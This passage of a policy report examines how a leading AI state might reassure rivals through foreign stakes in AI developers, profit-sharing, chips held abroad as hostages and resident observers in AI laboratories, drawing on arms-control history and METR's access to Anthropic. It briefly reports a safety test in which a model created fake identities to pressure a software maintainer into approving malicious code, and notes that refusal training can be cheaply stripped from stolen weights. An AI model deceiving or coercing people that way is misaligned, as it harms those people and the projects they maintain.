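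The funds have published little about the size of these stakes. *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese, 2026) reports MGX's statement that its unrealised gain on Anthropic was about $20 billion at the close of the first day's trading. Anthropic was then worth about $1.75 trillion, so the gain alone equals slightly more than 1 percent of the company's value. MGX also bought shares in the public offering, which sold only Class A stock, so it has at least some votes. In its latest purchase, TSMC Partners, an arm of the Taiwanese chipmaker, bought Class N shares, which carry no votes. Anthropic (2026) lists it among seven companies that together paid about $26 billion for Class N shares.

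SoftBank has a much larger stake in OpenAI, and said in February 2026 that its latest commitment would raise that stake to about 13 percent. But the OpenAI Foundation appoints and can remove the company's directors, so SoftBank can't vote them out. MGX has backed all three developers. It co-led OpenAI's $122 billion round in March and joined xAI's $20 billion round in January, according to Ya Libnan's *UAE’s MGX raises one of the biggest AI funds ever* (2026).

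### How American law weakens a foreign stake

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government agencies, can block a foreign investment or attach conditions to it. A 2018 law lets it review even a small stake in a company that works with critical technology if the stake brings a board or observer seat, access to non-public technical information, or a part in important decisions about the technology. A small stake that brings none of these usually escapes review, so a foreign fund that wants a quick deal has a reason not to ask for these rights.

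The committee can also cap a foreign investor's ownership or restrict its votes and access to information (Bostrom, 2025, *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*). These limits protect American secrets, but they remove the rights that might let a foreign government notice a broken promise or object to it.

An investor without formal rights can still influence a company that hopes for more of the investor's money. In a memo to staff that *Wired* published in July 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company would seek Gulf investment but wanted to keep it narrowly financial, because the prospect of future funding could give investors soft power. This influence fades once the company has enough money. English kings likewise cared less about old lenders after they found new ones. Zinner puts Anthropic's proceeds from its offering and the accompanying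 private sale at about $117 billion.

### The case for letting rivals buy in

Bostrom thinks the United States should invite its rivals to invest in its AI developers. In his model, one or more companies develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most kinds of intellectual work. Investors anywhere, including governments that America considers strategic rivals, can buy shares, perhaps up to 20 percent per country. Some shares carry many more votes than others, and the company could reserve those for citizens of countries that accept common rules on AI. The American government promises not to nationalise the company, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell.

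A rival that owned shares in the leader's AI developers would have a reason to welcome the leader's success. A government that owned a fifth of a developer would damage its own property if it sabotaged that developer's data centres. Officials and rich families in both countries might also own shares, and they would lobby against any seizure. International companies use the same method when they bring in prominent local families as co-investors in a pipeline or mine in an unstable country.

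The gains can already be large for a small state. MGX's $20 billion is more than 3 percent of the United Arab Emirates' annual output. Bostrom also argues that foreign shareholding would spread the benefits more widely than a project owned by the American government, which would exclude about 96 percent of the world's people. Foreign shareholding relies on existing company law, so nobody has to spend years negotiating a new international organisation.

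A 20 percent stake would not prevent an attack in the worked case from the start of this report, where the declining state needed a guaranteed 42 percent of the future flow of benefits to prefer peace. With 20 percent, peace is worth 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8 to that state, compared with 9 from war. The stake would be enough if war destroyed more than about half of the flow instead of a tenth, so it could help when war already looks ruinous.

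But that calculation overstates what the rival would receive, because it treats a fifth of one company as a fifth of everything the leader gains. Much of the gain would go to customers, other companies and the leader's armed forces rather than to the developer's profits. A rival that fears losing its sovereignty may also decide that no dividend would make up for the loss. Bostrom concedes that a country like China would probably keep its own AGI projects even if it owned a large stake and trusted the United States to respect it. The American government might still refuse to sell China the best systems, and faster American growth could turn into military superiority. He expects shareholding to make the race only slightly less urgent, unless rivals come to see racing itself as extremely dangerous.

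### Proposals to share AI profits

Foreigners could share in the gains from AI without owning stakes in its developers. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposed that AI companies sign a binding promise to give away part of their profits if those profits became enormous. The companies would sign early, when the expected cost was low because nobody knew which of them would succeed.

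Its illustrative schedule works like an income tax, with bands set as shares of world output. A company owes nothing on profits below 0.1 percent of world output, 1 percent on profits between 0.1 and 1 percent, 20 percent on profits between 1 and 10 percent, and 50 percent on anything above that. If world output were $120 trillion and a company's profits were 2 percent of that, or $2.4 trillion, it would owe about $11 billion in the 1 percent band and $240 billion in the 20 percent band, roughly a tenth of its profits in total.

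No leading developer appears to have signed such a clause, and OpenAI has moved away from a similar idea. It originally capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with the rest going to its nonprofit. In 2025 it dropped the cap and gave the nonprofit a stake of about 26 percent. A public wealth fund that OpenAI proposed in April 2026 would have paid American citizens, so it would not reassure a foreign government.

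Other proposals would give governments shares in a joint project. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* draws heavily on Intelsat, the satellite organisation founded in 1964, in which countries' votes depended on how much they invested in the system and used it. The precedent is encouraging in that the United States, which led the world in communications satellites and began with 61 percent of the organisation, accepted rules in the 1970s that limited any member to 40 percent of the votes. Sharing ownership kept America's partners in the project, but its main rival, the Soviet Union, stayed out and helped set up a competing system, Intersputnik.

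Profit-sharing contracts have the same weakness as shares. They bind a company, but its home government can still tax it, take it over or forbid it to send money abroad.

### Who holds the hostage

A foreign investor that buys a stake in an American developer gives the United States a hostage, because Washington could seize the stake. Abu Dhabi would risk a $20 billion gain if it quarrelled with Washington. The United States has no property of its own at risk in the arrangement, so it would lose none by breaking its word to Abu Dhabi.

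Ownership does little to protect property that another government controls. Days after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of its central bank reserves, nearly half the total. Russia still legally owned the money but could not spend it.

Russia had limited means to retaliate. It restricted Western investors' accounts and seized some of their Russian businesses. In December 2025, European governments made their freeze on Russian assets indefinite but shelved a plan to lend the money to Ukraine, partly because Belgium, where most of it was held, feared lawsuits and reprisals. The threat of retaliation may have helped stop them from spending the money, but it did not get any of it released.

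The Suez Canal Company is a closer match, because it was a business with powerful foreign shareholders. Britain bought 44 percent of it in 1875, although the company's statutes limited each shareholder to ten votes. French investors owned most of the rest. Egypt nationalised the company in July 1956, twelve years before its concession was due to end, and promised compensation. Britain and France froze Egyptian assets, then invaded together with Israel. They withdrew under heavy American pressure, and Egypt kept the canal.

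Under a 1958 settlement, Egypt paid the Suez Canal Company's shareholders about 28 million Egyptian pounds, and the company kept its assets outside Egypt. Egypt had reason to settle because it wanted its frozen money back and hoped for foreign loans. A dominant AI state might want nothing comparable from the foreign shareholders in its AI companies. Egypt also kept the canal even though it was much weaker than the owners. Foreign owners of a company inside a dominant state would have far less chance of forcing that state to give anything back.

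Retaliation worked better for the Chinese owner of Nexperia, a chipmaker based in the Netherlands. The Dutch government took powers over the company in September 2025, and China responded by blocking exports from the company's Chinese factory. Carmakers soon ran short of simple but essential chips, and the Dutch suspended their order in November, although a court left the owner's shares under outside control. China got this concession because it controlled a factory that Europe needed. Similarly, TSMC, one of Anthropic's foreign shareholders, could hurt the United States by refusing to make chips, whether or not it owned shares in Anthropic.

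Independent courts are the best reassurance against seizure. In early 2026, the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic after the company refused to allow the use of its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In August, a federal judge ruled that the blacklisting was illegal retaliation for criticism of the Trump administration and ordered the Pentagon to rescind it, according to The Information's *U.S. Judge Orders Pentagon to Rescind Blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). So a company can win against the security services in court. But the case took months, and Congress can change the laws that judges apply.

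The government could also take away a stake's value without seizing it. A 90 percent tax on AI profits would apply equally to American and foreign owners, but the government could return the money to Americans through lower taxes or higher benefits. Or it could move the most valuable work into a secret government project with no shareholders. Bostrom suggests placing data centres and copies of the AI models abroad to make expropriation harder. Foreign governments would then have something to seize in response, which shares alone do not give them.

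### Partners own the shares

The current foreign owners are mostly from countries that are partners of the United States. Japan is a treaty ally, Singapore hosts American warships, and Qatar has the largest American military base in the Middle East. Their investments show that they expect to profit from American AI, but Beijing learns little from this about how the United States would treat an enemy.

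Some partners have had to choose between the United States and China. G42, the Abu Dhabi company that helped found MGX, sold its stakes in Chinese companies after pressure from the US government. Chinese investors face much tougher treatment. A 2024 law required ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or face a ban, and in January 2026 a new company took over much of that business. ByteDance kept just under 20 percent of the new company, and MGX became one of three investors with 15 percent each.

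Giving China a voting stake would send Beijing a much stronger signal, because the United States would have to give a rival information and influence that it now works hard to withhold. Congress would probably try to block such a stake, which would also make espionage easier. A non-voting stake would be safer but would give China only money, which the United States could freeze as soon as a crisis began.

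China could make a similar offer if it became the leader. Foreigners can already buy shares in Zhipu and MiniMax, two Chinese AI developers that listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. But the companies do much of their work on the mainland, where the Communist Party directs the courts, so American shareholders would have even less legal protection than Chinese shareholders have in the United States.

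Libya once held the kind of stake that Bostrom would offer to rivals. It bought into the Italian carmaker Fiat in 1976 for about $400 million, and eventually owned about 15 percent, with two seats on the board. In the 1980s, the Pentagon became reluctant to give Fiat contracts while Libya was an owner. Libya sold its shares at a large profit in 1986, for about $3 billion, but it lost its board seats once they became a problem for Fiat's business with the United States.

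## Computing power placed abroad as a hostage

Patell and Guest describe an arrangement in which the leading state would keep many of its AI chips in places it has little control over and use them remotely. If it broke its promise of restraint, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. By contrast, shares that foreigners own in American AI companies remain within the US government's reach.

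This is a form of escrow, with the host country as the third party. Unlike an audience cost, the penalty would not depend on voters or allies wanting to punish the leader. Patell and Guest think the United States would be very unlikely to agree to anything like this today, and they are not sure that it should.

### Why chips suit escrow better than money

One difficulty with escrow is deciding when to return the deposit. Suppose the United States deposited $500 billion for ten years. An aggressive government could wait ten years, collect the money and then exploit its lead. If the money were never returned, it would be a sunk cost and would not restrain the government.

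Chips avoid this problem because their owner can use them without getting them back. A company in San Francisco can train a model on chips in Abu Dhabi, so the chips can stay there indefinitely and the leader still has something to lose. Alternatively, the host could return the deposit a fixed time after the leader reached an agreed level of AI. That would protect rivals only for a limited time, which they could use to catch up or to negotiate a new international order.

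The second difficulty is the size of the deposit. A deposit large enough to outweigh the prize may be politically impossible, and it could still matter less as the leader grew richer. Patell and Guest suggest adding to the deposit as the economy grows, or depositing things that AI can't make more abundant, such as prized historical artefacts. Artefacts would stay rare, but a government seems unlikely to give up world domination to avoid losing them.

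The third difficulty is that a leader with overwhelming power could take the chips back by force. Patell and Guest's partial answer is that the host could destroy the chips as soon as it noticed an attack on another country. The leader would then have to strike its victim and the host at the same time, which is harder than striking the victim alone.

Unlike money, chips would also lose their value as a hostage unless the leader kept shipping more of them abroad. Emberson reports in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's stock of AI computing power has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If the leader's stock grew at that rate and it sent no more chips abroad, the share held abroad would halve every seven months. Rivals would have some warning, because they would see the shipments stop months before the hostage became worthless.

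### The data centres in the Gulf

The nearest real cases are the large data centres that American companies and Gulf governments are building together. In May 2025, during President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi, the American and Emirati governments announced a campus that would eventually draw 5 gigawatts of power. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes it as part of a technology partnership between them. The Emirates wanted an industry to replace oil, and American companies wanted land, energy and customers. Neither government described the chips as security for an American promise.

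Most of the campus is still only planned. Its first phase, Stargate UAE, is a $30 billion, 1-gigawatt cluster. EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) reported in late October that the first 200 megawatts were still expected to start operating this year. In Saudi Arabia, the state-backed company Humain plans more than 6 gigawatts and says it is on schedule, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *Gulf data centre projects go ahead despite war risks* (2026, in Arabic).

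The first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE are small by current standards. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that just over 60 very large sites, some still under construction, have the computing power of about 12 million H100s, an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of measurement. That is about 27 percent of the world's AI computing power, which implies a world total equivalent to about 44 million H100s. If the 200 megawatts used Nvidia's 2025 chips, they would add the equivalent of very roughly 200,000 H100s, or half of one percent. At the current rate of growth, the world adds that much every two days.

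Ownership of the chips is mixed. Microsoft runs its own chips in the Emirates, and in November 2025 the US government allowed Humain and G42, which leads the campus, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each. A chip that G42 has bought is a poor hostage because, if the Emirates destroyed it, an American customer would lose the use of it but the Emirates would lose the property. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* describes a site where Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. Copying that arrangement abroad would put more American money at risk.

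Security at the site is just as much of a problem. Emirati forces are responsible for their own territory, but The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) places the campus near Al Dhafra Air Base, where the United States keeps troops. Washington would therefore already have soldiers nearby if it wanted to take its chips back.

The war with Iran showed how vulnerable these buildings are. In March 2026, Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the Emirates and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's services in the region were still disrupted in September. Iran's armed forces also named Stargate UAE as a possible target. Emirati officials now expect to spread the later phases across the country and are considering underground sites and air defences.

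This partly supports the hostage idea, because it suggests that a weak state can put a data centre out of action for months. But a hostage restrains its owner only if the owner can keep it safe by behaving well. If the United States expected to lose the chips in the next regional war anyway, the host's threat to destroy them would restrain it less.

### What American law requires

Under American law, a company needed a licence to ship advanced chips to China. But until November 2026, a data centre in a third country could rent the same chips to a Chinese customer over the internet without a licence, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the agency that controls exports, had held since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export.

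The agency largely closed this gap on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires exporters to have a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that they know will supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already serve such companies have 90 days, until mid-February, to obtain a licence. The rule exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use.

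According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule's threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", counted across data centres that work as one. That is only about 750 H100s, which would draw roughly one megawatt. The rule also covers a data centre that takes on a large Chinese customer after the chips arrive.

Separate licensing requirements cover exports of advanced chips to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. The new rule extends such requirements to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States if the exporter files reports. The US government also says it may punish countries that tolerate evasion, for example by restricting their exports to the United States or cutting off their supply of chips.

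All of this extends American control over chips that have left the country, whereas a hostage requires America to give up control. If the Emirates seized the chips after an American breach and let a Chinese company train models on them, that would violate the rule, and Washington could refuse to sell the Emirates more chips. A serious escrow agreement would therefore need its own legal basis, probably an act of Congress that protected the host from punishment for carrying it out.

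### If 30 percent of the chips were abroad

Suppose the leader has 100 units of computing power, with 70 at home and 30 abroad. It breaks its word and the host destroys all 30. New deliveries would replace the lost chips in about 2.6 months if the leader's total had been growing 3.3-fold a year, or in about 4.5 months if it had been doubling each year.

The leader would still have less computing power than it had planned, but the gap would soon be small as a share of the total. After a year of 3.3-fold growth, it would have 300 units instead of 330, or 9 percent fewer. After two years, it would have about 3 percent fewer.

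A bigger deposit would help less than one might expect. Even if the leader had kept all 100 units abroad and lost every one, its suppliers would deliver another 100 in seven months. A compute hostage is therefore weakest when the leader is expanding fastest, because the leader can then replace its losses soonest.

A short delay is also a small penalty compared with the prize. If the host's action only delayed domination by 2.6 months, the leader would lose about 1 percent of the prize, assuming the 5 percent discount rate used earlier and periods of one year. Domination worth 1,000 now would be worth 989 after the delay.

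The delay matters much more if the leader is only narrowly ahead. Losing 2.6 months would wipe out most of a three-month lead, and the rival might catch up or organise its defence. It would matter much less to a leader two years ahead. It would also matter less if the leader had already used its AI to design and build new weapons, since those weapons would keep working after the chips were gone.

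If TSMC also halted new deliveries when the host destroyed the 30 units, the leader would have 30 percent less computing power for as long as the halt lasted. The two penalties together are much stronger than either alone, but they require two foreign parties to defy the leader at once.

So far, the example assumes that the leader leaves its work where it is. Suppose 60 of the 100 units run critical work, such as weapons research and military planning, and the other 40 serve ordinary customers. If the leader runs the same mix of work at home and abroad, destroying the chips abroad stops 30 percent of the critical work.

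But the leader can prepare by moving its critical work home first. The files of even a very large AI model take minutes to copy over a fast connection, and the 70 units at home have room for all 60 units of critical work. If the host then acted, the leader would lose 30 of the 40 units that serve customers and none of its weapons research. The penalty would be only commercial, though customers would be furious and the companies would lose a lot of money.

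After such a move, losing the chips abroad would threaten the critical work only if they made up more than 40 percent of the leader's total. At 60 percent, the leader would have only 40 units at home and would lose a third of its critical work. The host could watch for a sudden drop in electricity use, which would suggest that the leader was moving its work out, but the leader could hide the move by running pointless calculations on the chips. The share abroad is easier to check than what the chips are doing, so an agreement would probably have to set that share very high.

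### Whether the host would act

Once a host had decided to act, it could cut the power within minutes, and a government that controls the local grid wouldn't need to enter the building. A power cut is also reversible, so a mistake would do less harm. Destroying the chips would take longer unless the host had prepared for it.

Recognising a breach could take much longer. An invasion would be obvious within hours, but investigators might need weeks to trace a cyberattack or an influence campaign. Patell and Guest's answer to theft works only if the host notices the theft while it can still reach the switch. A leader with superhuman hacking ability might disable the switch before doing anything else.

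The Emirates would probably not dare to act, because they depend on American help against Iran and on American licences for chips. Washington could also freeze MGX's stake in Anthropic. *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) reports that OpenAI has signed agreements on energy, investment and public services in Abu Dhabi, and that funds in the region are discussing whether to join OpenAI's next financing round.

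Switching off the cluster would also hurt the Emirates. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has said that the finished Stargate cluster could connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced AI models. A government that ran its ministries on the cluster would be reluctant to switch it off, especially on behalf of a distant country.

China has its own reason to doubt the Emirates as a host. The Straits Times reports that the Emirates agreed to cut their AI ties with China in return for Nvidia chips and other American technology. From China's point of view, the United States would be placing its chips with a partner that had recently taken the American side.

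### Neutral, joint and rival hosts

China might find a neutral host more believable. Brazil, for example, trades heavily with China and has no American bases. An American company could put its own chips there under the exemption in the new rule. But a neutral country has less reason to risk a superpower's anger for someone else's sake, and a dominant leader could offer it a great deal to do nothing. The best reason to expect the host to act is that it might fear becoming the leader's next target and prefer to cut the power while that could still hurt the leader.

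The leader could also divide the chips among several countries. Suppose five hosts hold 6 units each, and each independently has an even chance of acting. The leader would lose 15 units on average, the same as if one host held all 30 with the same chance of acting. But the chance that the leader loses nothing falls from 50 percent to about 3 percent. To be sure of losing nothing, the leader would have to bribe, threaten or disable five governments instead of one.

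That calculation treats the five decisions as independent, and they probably wouldn't be. A show of force that frightened one host would frighten the others. Spreading the computing power across several hosts therefore protects rivals well against a bribe or a technical failure, but poorly against a leading state that all the hosts fear.

The rival would have the strongest motive to act. If the United States attacked China, China would lose little by cutting the power to American chips on its soil. But China would also be tempted to seize the chips when the United States had done nothing wrong, because a large American data centre would be very valuable to it. Cottier (2026) estimates in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has only 7 percent of the computing power of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in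 Tennessee.

The economist Oliver Williamson argued that a king who loves two daughters equally and must give one as a hostage should offer the ugly one, because her captors will be less tempted to keep her. Almost any government would like to keep AI chips, so the leader would need some way to make them useless to anyone who seized them, such as a remote lock.

A compromise would be to put the chips in a neutral country and let Chinese officials control the power switch. China, which has the motive to act, could then cut the power without getting the chips. But it might also do so over an unrelated dispute, so the United States would probably want the neutral host to be able to restore power after an investigation.

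### The risk to AI models

To use chips abroad for its best AI, the leader has to send its best models there. A model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, fit on a handful of storage drives. A host that copied them could give a rival the result of years of work. Patell and Guest also cite research showing that anyone who has a model's weights can cheaply remove its training to refuse dangerous requests.

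American export rules offer little specific protection for model weights held abroad. Morrison Foerster notes that the new rule removes an export category for model weights that the Biden administration created in January 2025 and the Trump administration had decided not to enforce. Companies can encrypt weights and process them inside protected parts of a chip, but a host country whose soldiers occupy the building has unlimited time to attack those protections.

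The leader could reduce the danger by running only older models abroad. But its most important work would then no longer depend on the foreign chips, and losing them would cost it mainly money. A compute hostage strong enough to reassure China would therefore have to run models whose theft the United States could not accept.

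## Foreign observers living inside national AI laboratories

A leading state that won't send its best models abroad could instead host a rival's engineers at its main AI laboratories for years, giving them passes, desks and housing.

Resident observers could tell their government what the laboratory was building, and expelling them would itself be a warning. If the agreement also gave them seats on the project's committees, they could argue against a decision before the leader carried it out. But observers can't switch off a data centre, and the leader loses nothing by ignoring them unless somebody outside acts on what they report.

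The information could still prevent a war. Kreps (in Kreps and colleagues) argues that the main danger is a long period in which nobody knows how close anyone is to AGI, because states may then miscalculate. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, think a standoff based on threats of sabotage would stay stable only if states could see well into each other's AI projects.

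### Votkinsk and Magna

In the INF Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. From July 1988, each could keep up to 30 inspectors at one factory on the other's territory for up to 13 years. The Americans went to Votkinsk, a closed Soviet city, and the Soviets went to Magna, Utah.

*INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, from an official American history, explains why the missile factory at Votkinsk needed monitoring. It had assembled the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and still assembled the SS-25, which the treaty allowed. The first stages of the two missiles were so similar that an SS-20 could have left the factory inside an SS-25 canister.

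The Americans could not enter the factory, but they watched its gates day and night, patrolled its perimeter, and weighed and measured every railcar big enough to hold a banned missile. They also had the right to X-ray the canisters, which would help them tell the SS-25 from the banned SS-20, because the SS-25's second stage was 20 centimetres longer. Eight times a year, they could choose a missile and look inside its open canister.

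The Soviet inspectors at Magna had less to look for. The factory had stopped making rocket motors for the American Pershing II missile in 1987, and the United States offered it for inspection to make the arrangement reciprocal. The inspectors used a tape measure and a fixed rod to check whether any cargo was longer than 3.68 metres and wider than 1.02 metres, the size of the Pershing's first stage.

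In March 1990, American inspectors found that they could do little when the Soviets refused to cooperate. When a missile left the factory on 1 March, Soviet officials had not yet agreed that the X-ray machine was ready for use, so the two sides left the missile's railcar in a building inside the American compound while their governments argued. On 9 March, the Soviets took it away and sent out two more missiles, all without X-rays. The inspectors could only take photographs, look inside the first canister and measure the other railcars by hand.

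The US secretary of state protested, experts from both countries spent five days at the site, and the machine was working by the end of the month. Both governments could tolerate a month of argument because three missiles would not have changed the balance of power. They also wanted the treaty to succeed, since they were negotiating another one on long-range missiles. The monitoring continued after the Soviet Union dissolved and ended on 31 May 2001, according to DTRA, the Pentagon agency that had taken over the American inspections.

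### British scientists in the Manhattan Project

British scientists had far better access to the American atomic bomb project. President Roosevelt and Prime Minister Churchill signed the Quebec Agreement in August 1943, and about two dozen members of the British mission later worked at Los Alamos, where they helped design the bomb. Others worked on separating uranium. The Americans kept the British away from the plutonium reactors at Hanford.

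Britain also had a formal say in the bomb's use, because it and the United States had promised not to use the bomb against anyone else without each other's consent. In July 1945 Britain consented to the attack on Japan. A refusal would have been very unlikely to stop the attack, since the United States had the bombs and the aircraft.

In September 1944, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that full cooperation would continue after the war unless both countries chose to end it. Roosevelt died seven months later, and American officials could not find their copy of the agreement. Most members of Congress knew nothing about these wartime promises when they passed the McMahon Act of 1946, which barred the government from sharing nuclear secrets with any foreign country. In 1948, Britain gave up its right to be consulted about using the bomb in return for a limited exchange of information.

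Despite the act, the British scientists could still use what they had learned. William Penney, who had worked at Los Alamos, led the project that produced Britain's first nuclear test in October 1952. The United States resumed broad cooperation in 1958, after Britain had tested a hydrogen bomb.

The British mission helped Britain catch up but did not bind the United States. Britain could wait six years for its own bomb because it did not expect an American attack. A rival of a leading AI state might need the knowledge much sooner, and the leader would be less willing to share it with an enemy than with a wartime ally.

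### Two expulsions from North Korea

From 1994, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency were continuously present at North Korea's Yongbyon nuclear complex to check that it was not producing plutonium. In December 2002, North Korea removed their seals and cameras and ordered them to leave.

Other governments knew within days that North Korea had expelled the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors. The agency referred the case to the UN Security Council in February 2003, but the Council imposed no sanctions on the nuclear programme until after North Korea's first nuclear test, in October 2006. The expulsion had given governments more than three and a half years' warning. They held several rounds of talks in that time, but none was willing to risk a war in which North Korean artillery could hit Seoul.

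Inspectors returned in 2007, and North Korea expelled them again in April 2009. It carried out its second nuclear test less than six weeks later.

### Outsiders in AI companies today

No leading AI developer appears to house observers from a rival state. The nearest arrangement is at Anthropic, an American company, whose *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" in October 2026 for a team from METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the company gave six METR employees equipment and space in its offices but can still require them to redact some sensitive findings.

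Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared such teams to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because Anthropic can withdraw any authority it gives METR. A government that invited foreign observers could also withdraw their authority, but only by breaking a treaty.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on eleven weeks at the company by METR staff equal to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The staff interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it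 had between March 2024 and October 2025.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety work and making its models more capable. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to the company's internal systems or unreleased models.

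METR's access was still valuable. For *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR's reviewers read a private version of Anthropic's August risk report and other unpublished data. They agreed with Anthropic that its models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought the models might already have crossed an early-warning threshold. The terms were also better than those for *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), a lighter METR review under an older arrangement. Anthropic could have vetoed that entire review, though it redacted nothing.

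Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and trade, requested METR's full assessment of Anthropic in November. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused in a letter of 4 December titled *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, but accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026) replied under the same title, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. If Anthropic won't show this evidence to legislators in a close American ally, it is unlikely to let Chinese officials see it every day.

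The British government's AI Security Institute tests American companies' models by agreement with them. Bot Mutiny reports that in one test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure the maintainer of a real software project into approving malicious code. Testing a model that a company provides can reveal serious problems like this, but it doesn't show what else the company is building. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (September 2026) asked whether companies should still be able to decide for themselves which models need independent tests.

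### What residents could check, and what they would miss

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of checks on large-scale AI work. Some rely on the chips or on devices attached to them, and others rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. Resident observers could help with several of the technical checks by reading power sensors to estimate how much computing a site was doing and by inspecting the devices that monitor its network traffic.

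Observers could also repeat part of a training run. They would pick a short stretch at random, start from the copy of the model that the laboratory had saved at that point, and run the declared code on the declared data. If the result didn't match the laboratory's next saved copy, they would ask for an explanation. This would take much less computing than repeating the whole run. It would show whether the laboratory had recorded that run honestly, but not whether it was training another model elsewhere.

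Observers who live at a laboratory can notice things that sensors don't measure, such as the best researchers moving to another building. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov guessed that the Americans were working on an atomic bomb because leading physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. A resident observer would have many more chances than Flyorov had to notice this kind of change, and might hear about it over lunch.

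The biggest weakness of resident observers is that they know little about sites where they don't live. While inspectors watched the plutonium facilities at Yongbyon, North Korea was secretly pursuing a second route to the bomb using enriched uranium. American officials accused it of this in 2002, and in 2010 it showed a visiting American scientist a modern enrichment hall.

The same problem would be worse with AI. Posting a team of 30 at each of the 60 or so very large sites that Epoch AI counted would take about 1,800 people, and they would still miss about 73 percent of the world's AI computing power. A leading state would struggle to hide a new one-gigawatt site from satellites, but a 20-megawatt site could hold about 15,000 H100s and look like any other data centre.

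Observers may also have full access and still not know how to interpret what they see. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. There is also no agreed way to tell how close a state is to a decisive advantage. Even at Anthropic, METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and a rival's observers would probably choose the more frightening ones.

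### Secrecy and espionage

Vaynman and Volpe, in Kreps and colleagues, argue that AI is unusually hard to inspect because its military and civilian uses are closely connected and often work in the same way. To verify limits on military AI, inspectors would have to look deeply into a country's military and economic secrets. At Votkinsk, the Americans could learn most of what they needed by measuring a missile's length, without learning how to build one. In AI, the important secret may be a training method that an engineer can understand in an afternoon and remember for years.

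The British mission shows how much a single spy can reveal. One of its members at Los Alamos, the physicist Klaus Fuchs, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945. Britain was an ally, and Fuchs was hiding his loyalties, but a leading AI state that admitted Chinese observers would have to assume from the start that all of them reported to Chinese intelligence, because their job would be to report to their government.

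Supporters of resident observers can reply that the leader doesn't have to let observers see everything. The Americans at Votkinsk lived on about two and a half acres. They had to ask a full day ahead to leave the compound, were often refused, and always had an escort. An AI laboratory could similarly let observers see the chips, power meters and test results but not the code. Such restrictions protect secrets well, but the leader could also do its most threatening work where observers aren't allowed.

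Regular rotation would limit how much any one observer learned. It would also give the laboratory less time to win observers over, which is a risk even among people with good intentions. Bot Mutiny reports that one member of the METR team discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and that METR had a colleague without that conflict review the member's work. At Votkinsk, two American colonels took turns as team chief every three or four weeks for the first 16 months. But rotation does little against espionage, because an intelligence agency can piece together what each observer remembers. Newcomers are also less likely to notice changes.

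If the leader and its rival had observers in each other's laboratories, either country would lose its own access if it expelled the other's observers. The leader would lose less, because its observers would be watching a weaker programme. It might still value that access if it feared that the rival was catching up or preparing an attack.

The leader could also let observers see sensitive evidence but allow them to send home only answers to agreed questions. METR's published estimate works somewhat like this. Outsiders can learn from it that Anthropic is moving about twice as fast, but not how. But METR's staff have reasons to respect the limits, such as the hope of being invited back, that a Chinese engineer who returned to Beijing would not have.

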